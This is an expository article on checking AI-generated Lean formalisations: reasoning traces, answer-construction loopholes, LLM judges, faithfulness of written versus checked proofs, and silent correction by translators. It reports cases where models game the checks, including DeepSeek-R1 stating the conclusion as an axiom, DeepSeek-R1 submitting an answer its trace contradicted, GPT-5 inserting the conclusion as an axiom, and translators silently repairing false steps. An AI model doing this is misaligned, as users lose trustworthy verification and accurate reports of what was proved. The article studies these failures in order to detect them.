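DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces are visible, so Kim and colleagues could compare what the model wrote while translating with the code it produced. Two FOLIO problems illustrate what this comparison can reveal.

In Case 177, one premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo. The conclusion is that the United States won the most medals in the last summer Olympic games. To get from one to the other, a proof needs a rule that whoever wins the most medals at a place has won the most at the event held there. The key lines of the two models' translations, without the proofs, were:

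```
-- DeepSeek-R1
axiom usMedals : wonMostMedals US lastOlympic
theorem goal : wonMostMedals US lastOlympic

-- GPT-5
axiom P3 : WonMostMedalsInLocation US Tokyo
theorem goal : WonMostMedalsInEvent US LastOlympics
```

DeepSeek-R1's axiom and theorem are the same claim, so the accepted proof shows only that the claim follows from itself. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the event, even though it had written in its trace that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". Its answer, True, was correct, and many people would read the sentence about Tokyo the same way. But the step from the place to the event was what needed proving, and DeepSeek-R1 made it during the translation, where Lean could not check it.

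GPT-5 treated the place and the event as separate, failed to find a proof and added the conclusion as an axiom. Comparing the stages immediately revealed the added axiom. Although the proof compiled, GPT-5 answered Uncertain, apparently because it had identified the axiom as illegitimate. A system that checked only whether the proof compiled in Lean would have recorded a success.

The question in Case 41 is whether a design by Max is either evocative or dreamy. Most of the premises concern styles that Max adores. DeepSeek-R1 translated "by Max" as "adored by Max", a substitution stated in its trace. The trace then gave the answer as Uncertain, but the final output was True. The dataset's answer is False. The judge did not detect that the code had replaced one relation with another.

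The premises in this case give no information about a design that Max made but does not adore, so the dataset's answer seems to assume that Max adores the design. If so, the design is both evocative and dreamy, and the conclusion is false if "either … or" rules out both and true otherwise. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answer may therefore have come from how it read "or" rather than how it read "by". The trace does clearly show that the model reached one answer in its reasoning and submitted another.

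The two cases show that a trace can expose a flaw that the kernel cannot detect and that a language-model judge missed. They do not show how often this happens, because Kim and colleagues chose them as illustrations and both come from one model and one dataset. Nobody counted how many of DeepSeek-R1's mistranslations came with such a remark, or how many of its correct translations did. A model that reasons at length will probably express doubts about many translations that turn out to be fine. A trace without doubts is weak evidence that the translation is right, since a model can misread a premise without noticing.

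The trace is most useful for showing a reader which line of the code to inspect. After reading the remark about triviality in Case 177, a reader can confirm the problem from the English statement and the code alone. The trace doesn't have to be faithful for this purpose, because a remark that had no influence on the output is just as useful if it points to a real fault.

### Problems that ask for an answer as well as a proof

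Many competition problems ask for a number, a set or a formula. Most Lean benchmarks put the known answer into the theorem, so the model only has to prove it. If the answer is unknown, the model has to fill it in before proving the theorem, so it writes part of the formal statement itself.

*Formally Solving Answer-Construction Problems in Lean* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the 2026 AIME, an American school competition. The problem asks for the smallest possible length of a certain side of a triangle, and the answer is 245. But Lean also accepts a proof with the answer `sInf Property`, which means "the smallest number with the required property". A proof of that answer has to show little more than that such a triangle exists.

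Models often write solutions that compile in Lean but whose answers are not in an acceptable form. On 75 competition problems from 2026, GPT-5.4 produced 13 acceptable solutions and 19 of this kind. On 346 university-level problems from PutnamBench, it produced 8 acceptable solutions and 134 unacceptable ones, so counting every solution that compiled would give 142 instead of 8. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a model trained specifically to write Lean proofs, produced 7 acceptable solutions and 99 unacceptable ones on the same PutnamBench problems.

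Sun and colleagues block these answers by listing, for each problem, the constants that an answer may contain. For an AIME problem the list allows only plain numerals, so it permits 245 but not `sInf Property`. Their system checks each answer against the list before it looks for a proof, and none of its accepted solutions had an unacceptable answer. But the lists they generated by rule would have excluded the correct answer to 45 of the PutnamBench problems, and they had to fix those lists by hand.

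A list of constants is also a weaker safeguard when the answer is a set. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding all real numbers x with x² = 4. A model can answer {x | x² = 4}, which only restates the problem. This answer contains only elementary arithmetic and ordinary set notation, so it is hard to exclude with any list that allows sets defined by a condition.

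Lin, Zhang and colleagues proposed a stricter remedy in October 2026. One model suggests candidate answers and a second model, the prover, tries to prove them. The prover may add its own answer only if that answer and all the candidates are integers or finite decimals. A plain number cannot restate the question, so this rule works without anyone knowing the correct answer. But when the correct answer is a set, a function or an expression such as √2, the prover can't add it, so the problem stays unsolved if the candidates don't include it.

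The same study tests the translation by checking whether Lean accepts proofs of more than one answer. If a problem has exactly one answer but Lean accepts proofs of two, the formal statement must be wrong. One problem was to find how many children can share 12 candies if each gets 4. The translation dropped the last condition and required only that the answer divide 12, so Lean accepted both 3 and 6.

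Lin, Zhang and colleagues trained their provers to look for such double answers by giving a higher reward when one proof worked for two values. The provers found faults in 5.4% of the statements written by three open-weight translation models. In a somewhat different test of GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, they found faulty statements for 1.8% of the problems. Both figures are minimums, because a wrong statement may have only one provable answer, and a prover may fail to find a second one that exists.

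### Practical checks and what they miss

#### Try to prove both directions

One way to test the model's axioms is to keep them fixed and ask for a proof of the conclusion and a proof of its negation. If both proofs succeed, the axioms contradict each other. If the model may translate the problem again for each proof, both can also succeed because the two translations differ.

In the directed and nudged conditions, Kim and colleagues found between 7 and 11 FOLIO problems per model and condition in which both directions succeeded. Most of these cases came from faults in the problems themselves. One group of problems includes the premise that James works in the lab, followed by the premise that he neither works in the lab nor has a part-time job. After the researchers removed the faulty problems, no condition had more than four such cases left. Success in both directions therefore shows that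 something is wrong, but the error may be in the original English problem.

The test would not have caught DeepSeek-R1's translation in Case 177, because an axiom that states the conclusion makes the conclusion easy to prove but does not make its negation provable.

#### Look for contradictory assumptions

A reader can also ask a prover to derive `False` from the axioms, or from the assumptions of the theorem. One of the faulty statements that Lin, Zhang and colleagues found translates a problem about a school with 360 pupils, 15 of whom take none of three subjects. Its assumptions are that 360 pupils take at least one subject and that subtracting this number from 360 leaves 15. These imply 0 = 15, so Lean accepted both 115 and 125 as the number of pupils taking physics.

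If the prover fails to derive `False`, the assumptions may still be contradictory. Describing a situation in which they all hold is more convincing evidence that they are consistent. For the example at the start of this section, a world containing one blue, nice cat is enough. But consistent axioms can still be the wrong ones. Of the 105 cases in which GPT-5 added axioms, the judge classed only 12 as contradictions.

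#### Compare the stages

Comparing the code before and after the proof stage takes little compute and needs no judgement. This comparison found all 107 of GPT-5's added axioms, and a system that rejected any change would have blocked them. The comparison cannot find an error that was already in the translation when it was locked.

Translating the problem several times can help reveal those errors. In the two-stage experiment, the model translated "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" as a claim about at least one person in one run and about everyone in another. Such a disagreement shows the reader which line to check. Agreement between runs is less informative because a model can make the same mistake every time.

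#### Ask another model

A language model can judge whether the Lean code matches the English, but its verdicts need checking too. Kim and colleagues reviewed 50 of their judge's verdicts by hand and found that it had missed six errors, including replaced predicates, and had wrongly flagged translations that were logically equivalent to the original.

Judges seem to do worse on harder mathematics. In *ProofPatch* (2026), a judge assessed 84.5% of statements correctly overall, but on 143 graduate-level statements, only 40 of the 78 mismatches it reported were real. Formal evidence, such as a proof that a statement is false or that its assumptions are contradictory, flagged eight of those 143 statements, seven of them correctly. Formal tests therefore miss most mismatches, but their warnings are more reliable than a judge's.

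Using two judges helps. In *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026), a Lean expert reviewed 138 translations that both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had accepted, and scored only three below the threshold for a match. This is encouraging, but it comes from one expert and does not show how many good translations the judges rejected. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) also uses judges from different model families and tests the review process against human labels. It cites evidence that judges trained on the output of older models become less accurate on newer ones, so accuracy measured on older models may not hold for newer ones.

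Two judges can still make the same mistake. Lin, Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-6 Astra 225 statements for which Lean had accepted two different answers, although each problem had only one. Both judges approved 17 of them. Both reversed their verdicts on all 17 when they were told about the two answers and asked to explain, but this is not very impressive because the question strongly suggested the correct verdict.

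In *ProofPatch*, giving the judge formal evidence from the start made almost no difference to accuracy (84.0% with the evidence and 84.5% without it), because the judge already flagged most of the statements concerned. Letting the formal evidence overrule the judge worked slightly better. It changed seven verdicts, five of them correctly.

#### Read the trace for admitted doubts

The most useful passages in the trace are where the model chooses between two readings of a premise, writes that a goal has become trivial, or adds a fact that the problem does not mention. The reader should then compare the corresponding axiom with the English. The reader should also check that the answer in the trace matches the one the model submitted, which takes a few seconds and would have revealed a mismatch in Case 41. These checks do not help if the model never detected its mistake or if the developer does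 not release the trace.

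## Comparing the written argument with the checked proof

The written argument may be wrong even when the formal statement is right and its proof passes every check. The kernel treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, a rule known as proof irrelevance.

*Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the rule with Euclid's theorem that a triangle with two equal angles also has two equal sides. Euclid supposes that one side, AB, is longer than the other, AC. He cuts off a piece of AB equal to AC, ending at a new point D, and derives a contradiction. A much shorter Lean proof compares the triangle with its mirror image and never mentions D. Lean accepts both this proof and one that follows Euclid line by line.

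Departing from the written argument often helps a model produce a proof that passes the checker. Bastounis and colleagues point out that a model formalising a written proof usually revises its draft until Lean accepts it, and that any valid proof is enough. If the prose contains a real error, a faithful translation won't compile, so the model can only succeed by writing a different argument.

### Two small examples

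Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asserts that both factors are nonnegative when x ≥ −1. The factorization is wrong because at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 but the product equals −1. The second claim is also wrong because x − 1 is negative whenever x is less than 1.

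The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). GPT-6 Astra found it and returned a Lean proof that compiled. A proof of this kind can be very short:

```
theorem p_nonneg (x : ℝ) (h : x ≥ -1) :
    x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 ≥ 0 := by
  have factored : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [factored]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg (x - 1)) (by linarith)
```

The `have` line contains the factorisation, and `ring` proves it by algebra. The last line uses the fact that a square times a nonnegative number is nonnegative. `ring` would fail if the `have` line contained the factorisation from the prose. But the model changed the factorisation in that line, so a user who checks only that the file compiles could believe the false one in the prose.

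The other example starts from a correct proof. A real matrix A is symmetric if aᵢⱼ = aⱼᵢ for all i and j. The theorem is that the trace of A², the sum of its diagonal entries, is at least 0. The written proof changes to a basis in which A is diagonal, with diagonal entries λᵢ. The trace doesn't depend on the basis, so the trace of A² is the sum of the λᵢ², which can't be negative.

GPT-6 Astra's Lean proof works directly with the entries of the original matrix. The trace of A² is the sum of all the products aᵢⱼaⱼᵢ, and by symmetry each product is aᵢⱼ². For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), the written proof adds the squares of the eigenvalues, 3² and (−1)², while the Lean proof adds the squares of the entries, 1, 4, 4 and 1. Both sums are 10. But Lean has not checked that a symmetric matrix can be diagonalized, which the written proof needs. This does no harm here because that is a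 standard theorem. In a research paper, the step missing from the Lean proof may be a new lemma that nobody else has checked.

These are single exchanges, chosen to make a point, so they show that a model can do this but not how often it does. The user also asked for code that compiles, and a model told to stop and report any step that fails might have behaved better.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

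In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), OpenAI fully formulated its results in Lean. The main theorem, as described in OpenAI's code repository *NavierStokesAndEuler*, is that for every positive viscosity there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth external force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts for all time. There is also a version for periodic flows.

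OpenAI has proved this theorem. Unlike some of the papers OpenAI released in October, this paper includes its main result in the Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They object that Lean checked a different proof from the written one, and they give two examples.

#### A bound that needs one more derivative

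One lemma in the paper concerns functions F on a torus, a square whose opposite edges are joined. N is the derivative in a fixed direction, and N⁻¹F is the function with average zero whose derivative in that direction is F. Write ‖G‖ᵣ for the largest absolute value that G or any of its derivatives up to order r takes. The two versions of the bound are:

Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Kₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

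Both proofs split F into waves, one for each pair k of whole numbers. Inverting N divides each wave by a number that can be as small as about 1/(1 + |k|), so it can enlarge the wave by a factor of about 1 + |k|. The paper assumes four more derivatives of F than it proves for the result. One of them offsets this factor, and the other three leave terms that shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³. The Lean proof uses terms that shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)⁴, so it needs a fifth derivative. In two dimensions any power above 2 gives a finite sum, so both exponents work.

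The Lean bound is weaker because its right-hand side includes an extra order of derivatives and may be larger. Bastounis and colleagues found the same extra derivative in several related Lean results. The main theorem evidently doesn't need the sharper bound, since Lean accepted a proof without it. But a mathematician who wants to use the paper's lemma elsewhere can rely only on the written proof.

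#### A pressure estimate proved by another route

The other example comes from the part of the paper showing that two solutions have the same velocity. It is a bound on the contribution of the pressure difference near the edge of a large region of size R. Let w be the difference between the two velocities. B measures the size of w in the region, and A the size of its gradient. The constant C depends on the time span but not on R.

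Paper: (C/R) · [(B + 1) · B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4) · B^(3/4)]

Lean: C · [(B^(1/2) + 1) · (A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4) · B^(3/4)]

The Lean bound contains A, unlike the paper's, because the two proofs handle the Riesz transforms differently. These operators express the pressure in terms of the velocity. The paper bounds them in the L^(3/2) norm, which measures a function by integrating the 3/2 power of its size, and cites the literature for this bound. The Lean proof works in the L² norm, where the bound follows easily from the Fourier formula for the operators. But moving to L² brings in a derivative of w, and this derivative produces A. The model probably took this route because the L² bound is much easier to prove from scratch.

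Each bound has an advantage. The Lean version holds at every moment in the time span, while the paper's holds at almost every moment but doesn't need the gradient. Bastounis and colleagues call the two hard to compare.

Calling these differences "mistranslation", as they do, assumes that OpenAI meant to translate its written proof. According to its description, the repository contains formalisations of "the results presented in" the papers, which is compatible with proving those results differently. Mathematicians also change proofs when they formalise them. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, describes a project to formalise Maryna Viazovska's theorem on sphere packing. One part of the published proof relies on technical results that would have taken a long time to formalise, so the project's members found a more direct argument for the same claim. Using a different proof is reasonable,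 as long as nobody presents the Lean code as a check of the original text.

### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis and colleagues also make the theoretical claim that faithful translation into Lean is harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem. That problem is to decide whether a given program ever stops, and no program can solve it in general.

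Their argument starts from an imaginary textbook with a hidden assumption. The author numbers a list of polynomials with whole-number coefficients. For polynomial number e, written pₑ, the author defines nₑ as the smallest natural number n for which the equation pₑ(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets rₑ = 1/(nₑ + 1) and remarks that (rₑ + 1)² = rₑ² + 2rₑ + 1.

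The remark uses only school algebra, but rₑ exists only if the equation has no solution for some n. Bastounis and colleagues hold that a faithful translator must refuse to translate the passage when rₑ doesn't exist. Lean doesn't enforce this. For example, the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 for every n, so nₑ doesn't exist. But Lean's `sInf` returns 0 for an empty set of natural numbers, so a translation that uses it gets nₑ = 0 and rₑ = 1, and Lean accepts the identity.

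No program can decide in general whether nₑ exists. A classic result about polynomial equations shows that for any program, there is an equation with nine unknowns that has a solution exactly when the program halts on input n. With that equation, nₑ exists exactly when the program fails to halt on at least one input. No algorithm can decide this for every program, even with an imaginary device that solves the halting problem. Definitions that alternate more often between "for every" and "there is" make the problem harder still, without limit, which is precisely what "harder than any computational problem" means.

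The mathematics is correct, but it supports much less than the slogan suggests. It rules out a translator that gives the right verdict on every polynomial in an infinite list. It doesn't show how often such definitions occur in real papers, and few authors define a number whose existence encodes the halting problem. It also doesn't rule out settling individual cases. One line of arithmetic settled the example above, just as programmers can often prove that a particular program halts.

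The result also depends on a strict definition of a trustworthy translator as one that always produces either a faithful translation or a verdict that none exists. A less strict translator could state the existence of nₑ as a separate goal and leave it unproved. The reader would then see exactly what the textbook assumes, which seems more useful than a verdict that no faithful translation exists.

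The theorem matters even less to someone who already has a written proof and a Lean proof and wants to compare them. That comparison is hard work, but no theorem rules it out. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies in the two Navier–Stokes passages, and it found each one in just over three minutes. They had told the model that they suspected a mismatch, which made the task easier, and they describe the careful manual checking as very time-consuming. Finding one mismatch is also easier than showing that none remain.

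#### How often translation fails in practice

How often a translation into Lean changes a proof's meaning depends heavily on whether the written proof is correct. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged that it had changed the meaning of 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the system fixed a student's small mistake because the Lean statement would not compile otherwise. For example, one student had left out a transpose and multiplied matrices whose dimensions didn't match.

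Cornish and colleagues found the same problem when they put errors into 12,784 correct reasoning steps. All four specialised translators often turned false steps into true statements, which the researchers call silent correction. Kimina's mistranslation of the step about 3ˣ = 5 is an example. On the harder problems, Goedel did this most often of the four, although it was the best at translating correct steps. General-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.7 did it much less. Cornish and colleagues think silent correction is a side effect of training translators to produce correct Lean.

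Large projects can also formalise statements incorrectly. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had used models to translate 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, and that other models had done most of the checking for faithfulness. For one book, Meta reported that it had formalised 56% of the target statements. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users' response to the project. Jack McCarthy looked among that book's formalised statements for one without a fatal error and found none.

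So translation is fairly reliable for correct steps, at least in LeanSide's setting, but much less reliable for wrong ones, which are the steps a reader most needs to find.

### How to compare a written proof with a Lean proof

#### List the steps of the written proof

One way to compare the written argument with the checked proof is to record what each step assumes, what it concludes and which earlier results it cites. Mao and colleagues do this carefully for Euclid. They divide the written proof into steps that each make exactly one assertion, and every sentence must belong to a step. Each assertion must then appear in the Lean proof with the same meaning and in the same order, and any proposition the step cites must appear before it. A script can check the division, the order and the citations, but a human expert has to judge whether each formal assertion means the same as the written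 one.

Comparing the written argument with the checked proof is slow, but it finds gaps and errors. Mao and colleagues marked 33 unjustified assumptions and 17 other gaps in the first three books of Euclid's *Elements*, along with two wrong citations in the English edition. One citation pointed to the proposition on halving an angle where the proof needs the one on halving a line.

A formal proof has to fill gaps that the prose leaves open, so Mao and colleagues regard complete faithfulness as unattainable and their conditions as necessary but not sufficient. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) uses a looser test, in which a language model checks whether the two proofs follow the same overall strategy and agree on the substantive intermediate claims. The derivative bound in the Navier–Stokes proof might pass this test, but the pressure estimate would not.

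#### Find each step in the formal proof

The steps of the written argument usually appear in the checked proof as separate lemmas or as `have` lines. A lemma with a similar name may not state the same thing, so the reader has to compare the assumptions, the constants and words such as "every" and "almost every". The extra derivative in OpenAI's code appears only as `w.length + 5`, where `w` lists the derivatives taken of the result. A model can do the first search for matching steps, as GPT-6 Astra did, but a person should check the matches in both texts.

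#### Check that the main proof uses the step

A lemma can be in the repository and compile without contributing to the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues found another pressure estimate in OpenAI's code that the proof of the main theorem doesn't appear to use.

The command `#print axioms` can help test whether the main proof depends on the lemma. If the main theorem has a clean axiom report, a reader can replace the lemma's proof with `sorry`, rebuild the project and run the command on the main theorem. If `sorryAx` now appears in the list, the main proof depends on the lemma. The test can mislead, because a proof may cite a lemma without using it. Deleting the citation shows whether the proof still compiles without it.

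*ProofFlow* (2025) compares the two proofs by their dependency graphs, which show the steps that each step depends on. This would catch a Lean proof that skips a lemma. But Mao and colleagues object that ProofFlow doesn't check whether the tactics in each step use the premises the graph assigns to them.

#### Note where automation or a library took over

*Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example from a school competition. The problem is to prove that amc + am + mc + ac is at most 112 when a, m and c are natural numbers that add up to 12. The written proof adds 13 to the expression to get (a + 1)(m + 1)(c + 1). These three factors add up to 15, so their product is largest when each is 5, and the maximum of the original expression is 5 × 5 × 5 − 13 = 112. The Lean proof uses the fact that each number is at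 most 12 and tries all the combinations, at most 2,197 of them.

Lean has confirmed the answer but not the idea behind it. Wang and colleagues encourage this for problems with a limited range of values by prompting the model to ignore the written proof and check the cases. That is sensible for someone who wants a proof, but it doesn't help anyone check the written argument.

A Mathlib theorem can replace an argument in the same way. If a paper includes a two-page proof of a known result and the Lean proof cites Mathlib instead, Lean has checked the result but not the two-page proof.

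The table shows what a reader can conclude from each outcome.

| Outcome | Example | What Lean has confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| The same claim appears and the main proof uses it | A sentence of Euclid's with its own line in Lean | The claim, and its place in the argument |
| A weaker claim appears | Five extra derivatives instead of four | Only the weaker claim |
| The formal proof corrects the claim | (x − 1)²(x + 1) instead of (x − 1)(x + 1)² | The corrected claim, so the prose is wrong |
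| The step has no counterpart | Making the matrix A diagonal | Nothing about the step |
| Automation replaces the argument | Trying every combination of a, m and c | The conclusion but not the argument |
| The claim appears but the main proof doesn't use it | The extra pressure estimate | The claim, but not that the theorem rests on it |

### What automatic systems measure

Evaluations of systems that translate whole proofs mostly measure whether the formal theorem matches the original. *ProofBridge* (Jana, Kale and colleagues, 2025) uses two criteria. Lean must accept the theorem and proof, and the formal theorem must be equivalent to the original. The system finds Lean proofs similar to the written proof and shows them to the model as examples. On 244 competition problems, with 32 attempts each, this raised the share with the right theorem by 31.14 percentage points over the model it was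 built on, but raised the share that compiled by only 1.64 points. Neither criterion tests whether the Lean proof follows the written one, although the written proof is part of the input.

Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *AIProver*, do include the argument in their definition of success. A translation has to satisfy four conditions:

1. Lean accepts it.
2. The proof is complete, with no placeholders.
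3. The formal theorem says exactly what the original says.
4. The formal proof follows the strategy of the written proof, including its intermediate lemmas.

Lean can check the first two, and the others need a judge. The test of the third used 771 research-level theorems, most of them from the library of Mizar, another proof assistant. Two language models compared the Lean version with the original. They also compared a translation of the Lean version back into prose with the text the system had received. The table gives the share of theorems for which at least one of four attempts succeeded.

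| System | Compiles | Complete proof of the right theorem |
|---|---|---|
| AIProver alone | 94.8% | 36.7% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.0% | 34.1% |
| Codex with AIProver | 98.7% | 62.4% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 92.2% | 41.9% |
| Claude Code with AIProver | 100% | 79.8% |

AIProver helps both coding agents a lot, but even the best combination, which compiled something for every theorem, proved the right theorem only 79.8% of the time. The table has no column for the fourth condition because nobody scored it. Jana, Hoang and colleagues say that no reliable check for it exists yet and that language models judge proofs far less reliably than theorems. So at most 79.8% of the results meet all four conditions, and the true figure could be a lot lower.

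AIProver's training includes a rough substitute. A solved problem loses up to a tenth of its reward if the proof is much longer or shorter than a reference proof, because very short proofs tend to rely on automation. This penalty might discourage one-line brute-force proofs. It would do little in the trace example, where the two arguments are different but could easily be about the same length.

### Correctness and understanding

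Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, would say that readers lose something important when the prose doesn't match the Lean proof, even if the theorem is certainly true. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he accepts theorems that Lean has checked but calls doing so "basically an appeal to authority". On this view, mathematicians don't know that OpenAI's results are true until they have studied the proofs and convinced themselves.

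Friedman starts from Descartes, who wanted to accept nothing without being entirely convinced of it. Mathematicians can come close to this standard because they work with abstract objects. For example, someone can test the claim that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points by trying to picture a third. They soon see why there can't be one, so the attempt to refute the claim produces both belief and understanding. Lean automates the sceptic's job of rejecting any step that lacks justification, but it can't give readers the understanding they would gain by doing that job themselves.

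The comparison with authority is only partly fair. A reader who doubts Lean's result can run the check again or use a different kernel, which isn't possible with an expert's word. Mathematicians also routinely rely on published theorems whose proofs they haven't read, and very little of modern mathematics would count as known by anyone if knowledge required studying every proof personally. OpenAI's written proof, for example, cites a published bound on the Riesz transforms, while the Lean proof avoids that citation.

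A better reply is that correctness and understanding are separate benefits. Lee, writing two months before Friedman, lists them as different reasons to formalise a proof. The mathematician Peter Scholze proposed the Liquid Tensor Experiment in 2020 to establish that a difficult proof was correct. Other projects have taught participants something about the mathematics, because formalising a proof often leads people to a simpler informal one. A Lean proof can show that a theorem is true without explaining why. Readers may find that explanation in a written proof, but it is only worth having if the argument is sound.

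Friedman is therefore right that a certificate doesn't replace studying the proof, and it also doesn't show that the written argument is reliable. Where the written argument differs from the checked proof, it needs the same scrutiny from other mathematicians as any other paper, as Bastounis and colleagues recommend. Sometimes the Lean proof is the better one to learn from. For example, the Lean proof about the trace of A² is shorter than the written one, and a student can follow it without knowing diagonalisation.

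## Checking the written reasoning step by step

When a step of the written argument has no counterpart in the checked proof, a reader can turn that step into a small theorem and check it separately. The same method works for a whole reasoning trace:

1. Split the trace into single claims.
2. Record which assumptions and earlier claims each one depends on.
3. Translate each claim into a formal statement that it follows from those dependencies.
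4. Try to prove the statement.
5. Try to prove its negation.

### A worked example

Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof, which the model repaired while writing it in Lean. The false proof is short enough to check in full.

| Claim | Depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1)² for every real x | Nothing | Refuted |
| 2. x − 1 and (x + 1)² are nonnegative when x ≥ −1 | Nothing | Refuted |
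| 3. (x − 1)(x + 1)² is nonnegative when x ≥ −1 | Claim 2 | Proved |
| 4. x³ − x² − x + 1 is nonnegative when x ≥ −1 | Claims 1 and 3 | Proved |

Claim 1 fails at x = 0, where the sides are 1 and −1. One counterexample is enough to refute a claim about every real number, and Lean can confirm it:

```
example : ¬ ∀ x : ℝ, x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1) * (x + 1)^2 := by
  intro h
  have h0 := h 0
  norm_num at h0
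```

The proof assumes the factorisation under the name `h` and applies it to x = 0. The tactic `norm_num` then reduces the resulting equation to 1 = −1, which is false. Claim 2 also fails at x = 0, because x − 1 is −1 there.

The two sides of claim 1 differ by 2 − 2x², so testing x = 1 or x = −1 misses the mistake, while any other number reveals it. Someone checking the factorisation by hand might well try those two values first, because they are the roots of the polynomial.

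Claims 3 and 4 pass because the check only tests whether they follow from the claims they depend on. But claims 1 and 2 are false, and anything follows from a false assumption, so these passes mean very little. A pass establishes a claim only if everything the claim depends on has passed too.

When the proof assistant checks each step, the factorisation is the statement to prove. Translating it exactly as written therefore exposes the error that GPT-6 Astra repaired.

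### What each outcome means

| Outcome | What it shows | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | The formal claim follows from its assumptions | The translation changed the claim, or the assumptions contradict each other |
| Refuted | The formal claim is false | The translation left out a condition that the text takes for granted |
| Neither | Nothing yet | The step has a gap, the prover is too weak, or the translation is bad |

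Cornish and colleagues give an example of a misleading refutation. The step being checked was that a³ + b³ + c³ = 3 when a, b and c are the roots of x³ + 3x − 1, which is correct. The translator Herald kept the condition abc = 1 but dropped the condition that a, b and c are the roots. The numbers 1, −1 and −1 satisfy abc = 1, but their cubes add up to −1, so the prover refuted the step.

A failed proof can also point to a bad translation. *FormaTheoria* (2026) describes a system for formalising mathematical literature and includes a case where the translator left out the context that specified two objects in the source. The prover couldn't prove the statement without that context, and another agent found the omission by going back to the source.

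To refute a step, the prover should negate the whole implication, not only its conclusion. Suppose a trace goes from x ≥ 0 to x > 0. This step is wrong because x could be 0. Negating only the conclusion gives "x ≥ 0 implies x ≤ 0", which is also false. The negation of the whole step is that some x satisfies x ≥ 0 but not x > 0, and x = 0 proves it.

### Splitting the proof finely enough

If a proof goes from a to b and then from b to c, proving that a implies c checks neither step. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this a locality mismatch. In the polynomial example, claim 4 without its dependencies is the original theorem, so a good prover would prove it from scratch, without using the false factorisation.

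FaithSieve looks for the first wrong step in a written proof. A language model, instructed not to correct anything, splits the proof into smaller steps and arranges them in a tree of proof states. Each state lists the available assumptions and the current goal, as in Lean, but in ordinary language. If a proof covers odd and even m separately, for example, the tree branches into a state where m is odd and one where m is even.

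The type of step determines what needs checking. For a case split, the cases must cover every possibility. If a step adds a fact and also changes the goal, the system checks the fact first, so that an unjustified fact can't serve as a premise. A language model then picks out the suspicious steps, about a third of them on the olympiad problems. An arithmetic program handles pure calculations, and Lean handles the other claims whose translations pass a check that the meaning is unchanged. For a step that looks wrong, the system tries to prove the negation or find a counterexample. It records a timeout as inconclusive.

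One of the false steps it caught claims that X² + 7 is the sum of the squares of X² + 2, −1, −1 and −1. At X = 1 the left side is 8 and the right side is 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12. The Lean statement keeps all four polynomials as the proof gave them, so the prover couldn't fix the step by choosing different ones.

Another example starts from 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14, and the written proof concludes that a = 4/3. Lean accepted a proof that a is not 4/3. Wang and colleagues' explanation beside the Lean code gives the correct value as 4/5, which is also wrong. Adding twice the second equation to the first gives 30a = 48, so a = 8/5. The Lean proof is still valid because it only rules out 4/3, but readers who took it as support for the explanation would get the wrong value.

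Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, use a small language of their own instead of Lean. Every step has one of four types:

| Type | What the step does | How the system checks it |
|---|---|---|
| COMPUTE | Calculates a value | A program repeats the calculation |
| ASSUME | Takes a premise from the problem | A language model compares it with the problem |
| DEDUCE | Draws a conclusion by a stated rule | A language model judges the inference |
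| CONCLUDE | Gives the final answer | A language model judges whether it follows |

A program also checks that each step refers only to earlier ones. VeryTrace can handle subjects that would be awkward to write in Lean, such as family relationships or a robot's route through a grid, but a language model judges most of the logic. VeryTrace would probably treat the false factorisation as a DEDUCE step, since the claim is about every x rather than one calculated value, and the system would then not be guaranteed to catch the error.

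### How translators hide mistakes

The main difficulty is that a false step can pass the check if it is silently corrected first. Cornish and colleagues built FaithformBench to measure how often this happens.

The study started with 1,179 solutions that human experts had marked as free of errors. GPT-5.2 split these into steps, listed each step's dependencies, and wrote a false version of each of the 12,784 checkable steps. On average, three language models judged 97.8% of the changes effective, and people who audited 219 items mostly agreed. Each translator received both versions, and a prover tried to prove and to refute each translation. A faithful translator should produce a provable statement for the original step and a refutable one for the altered step.

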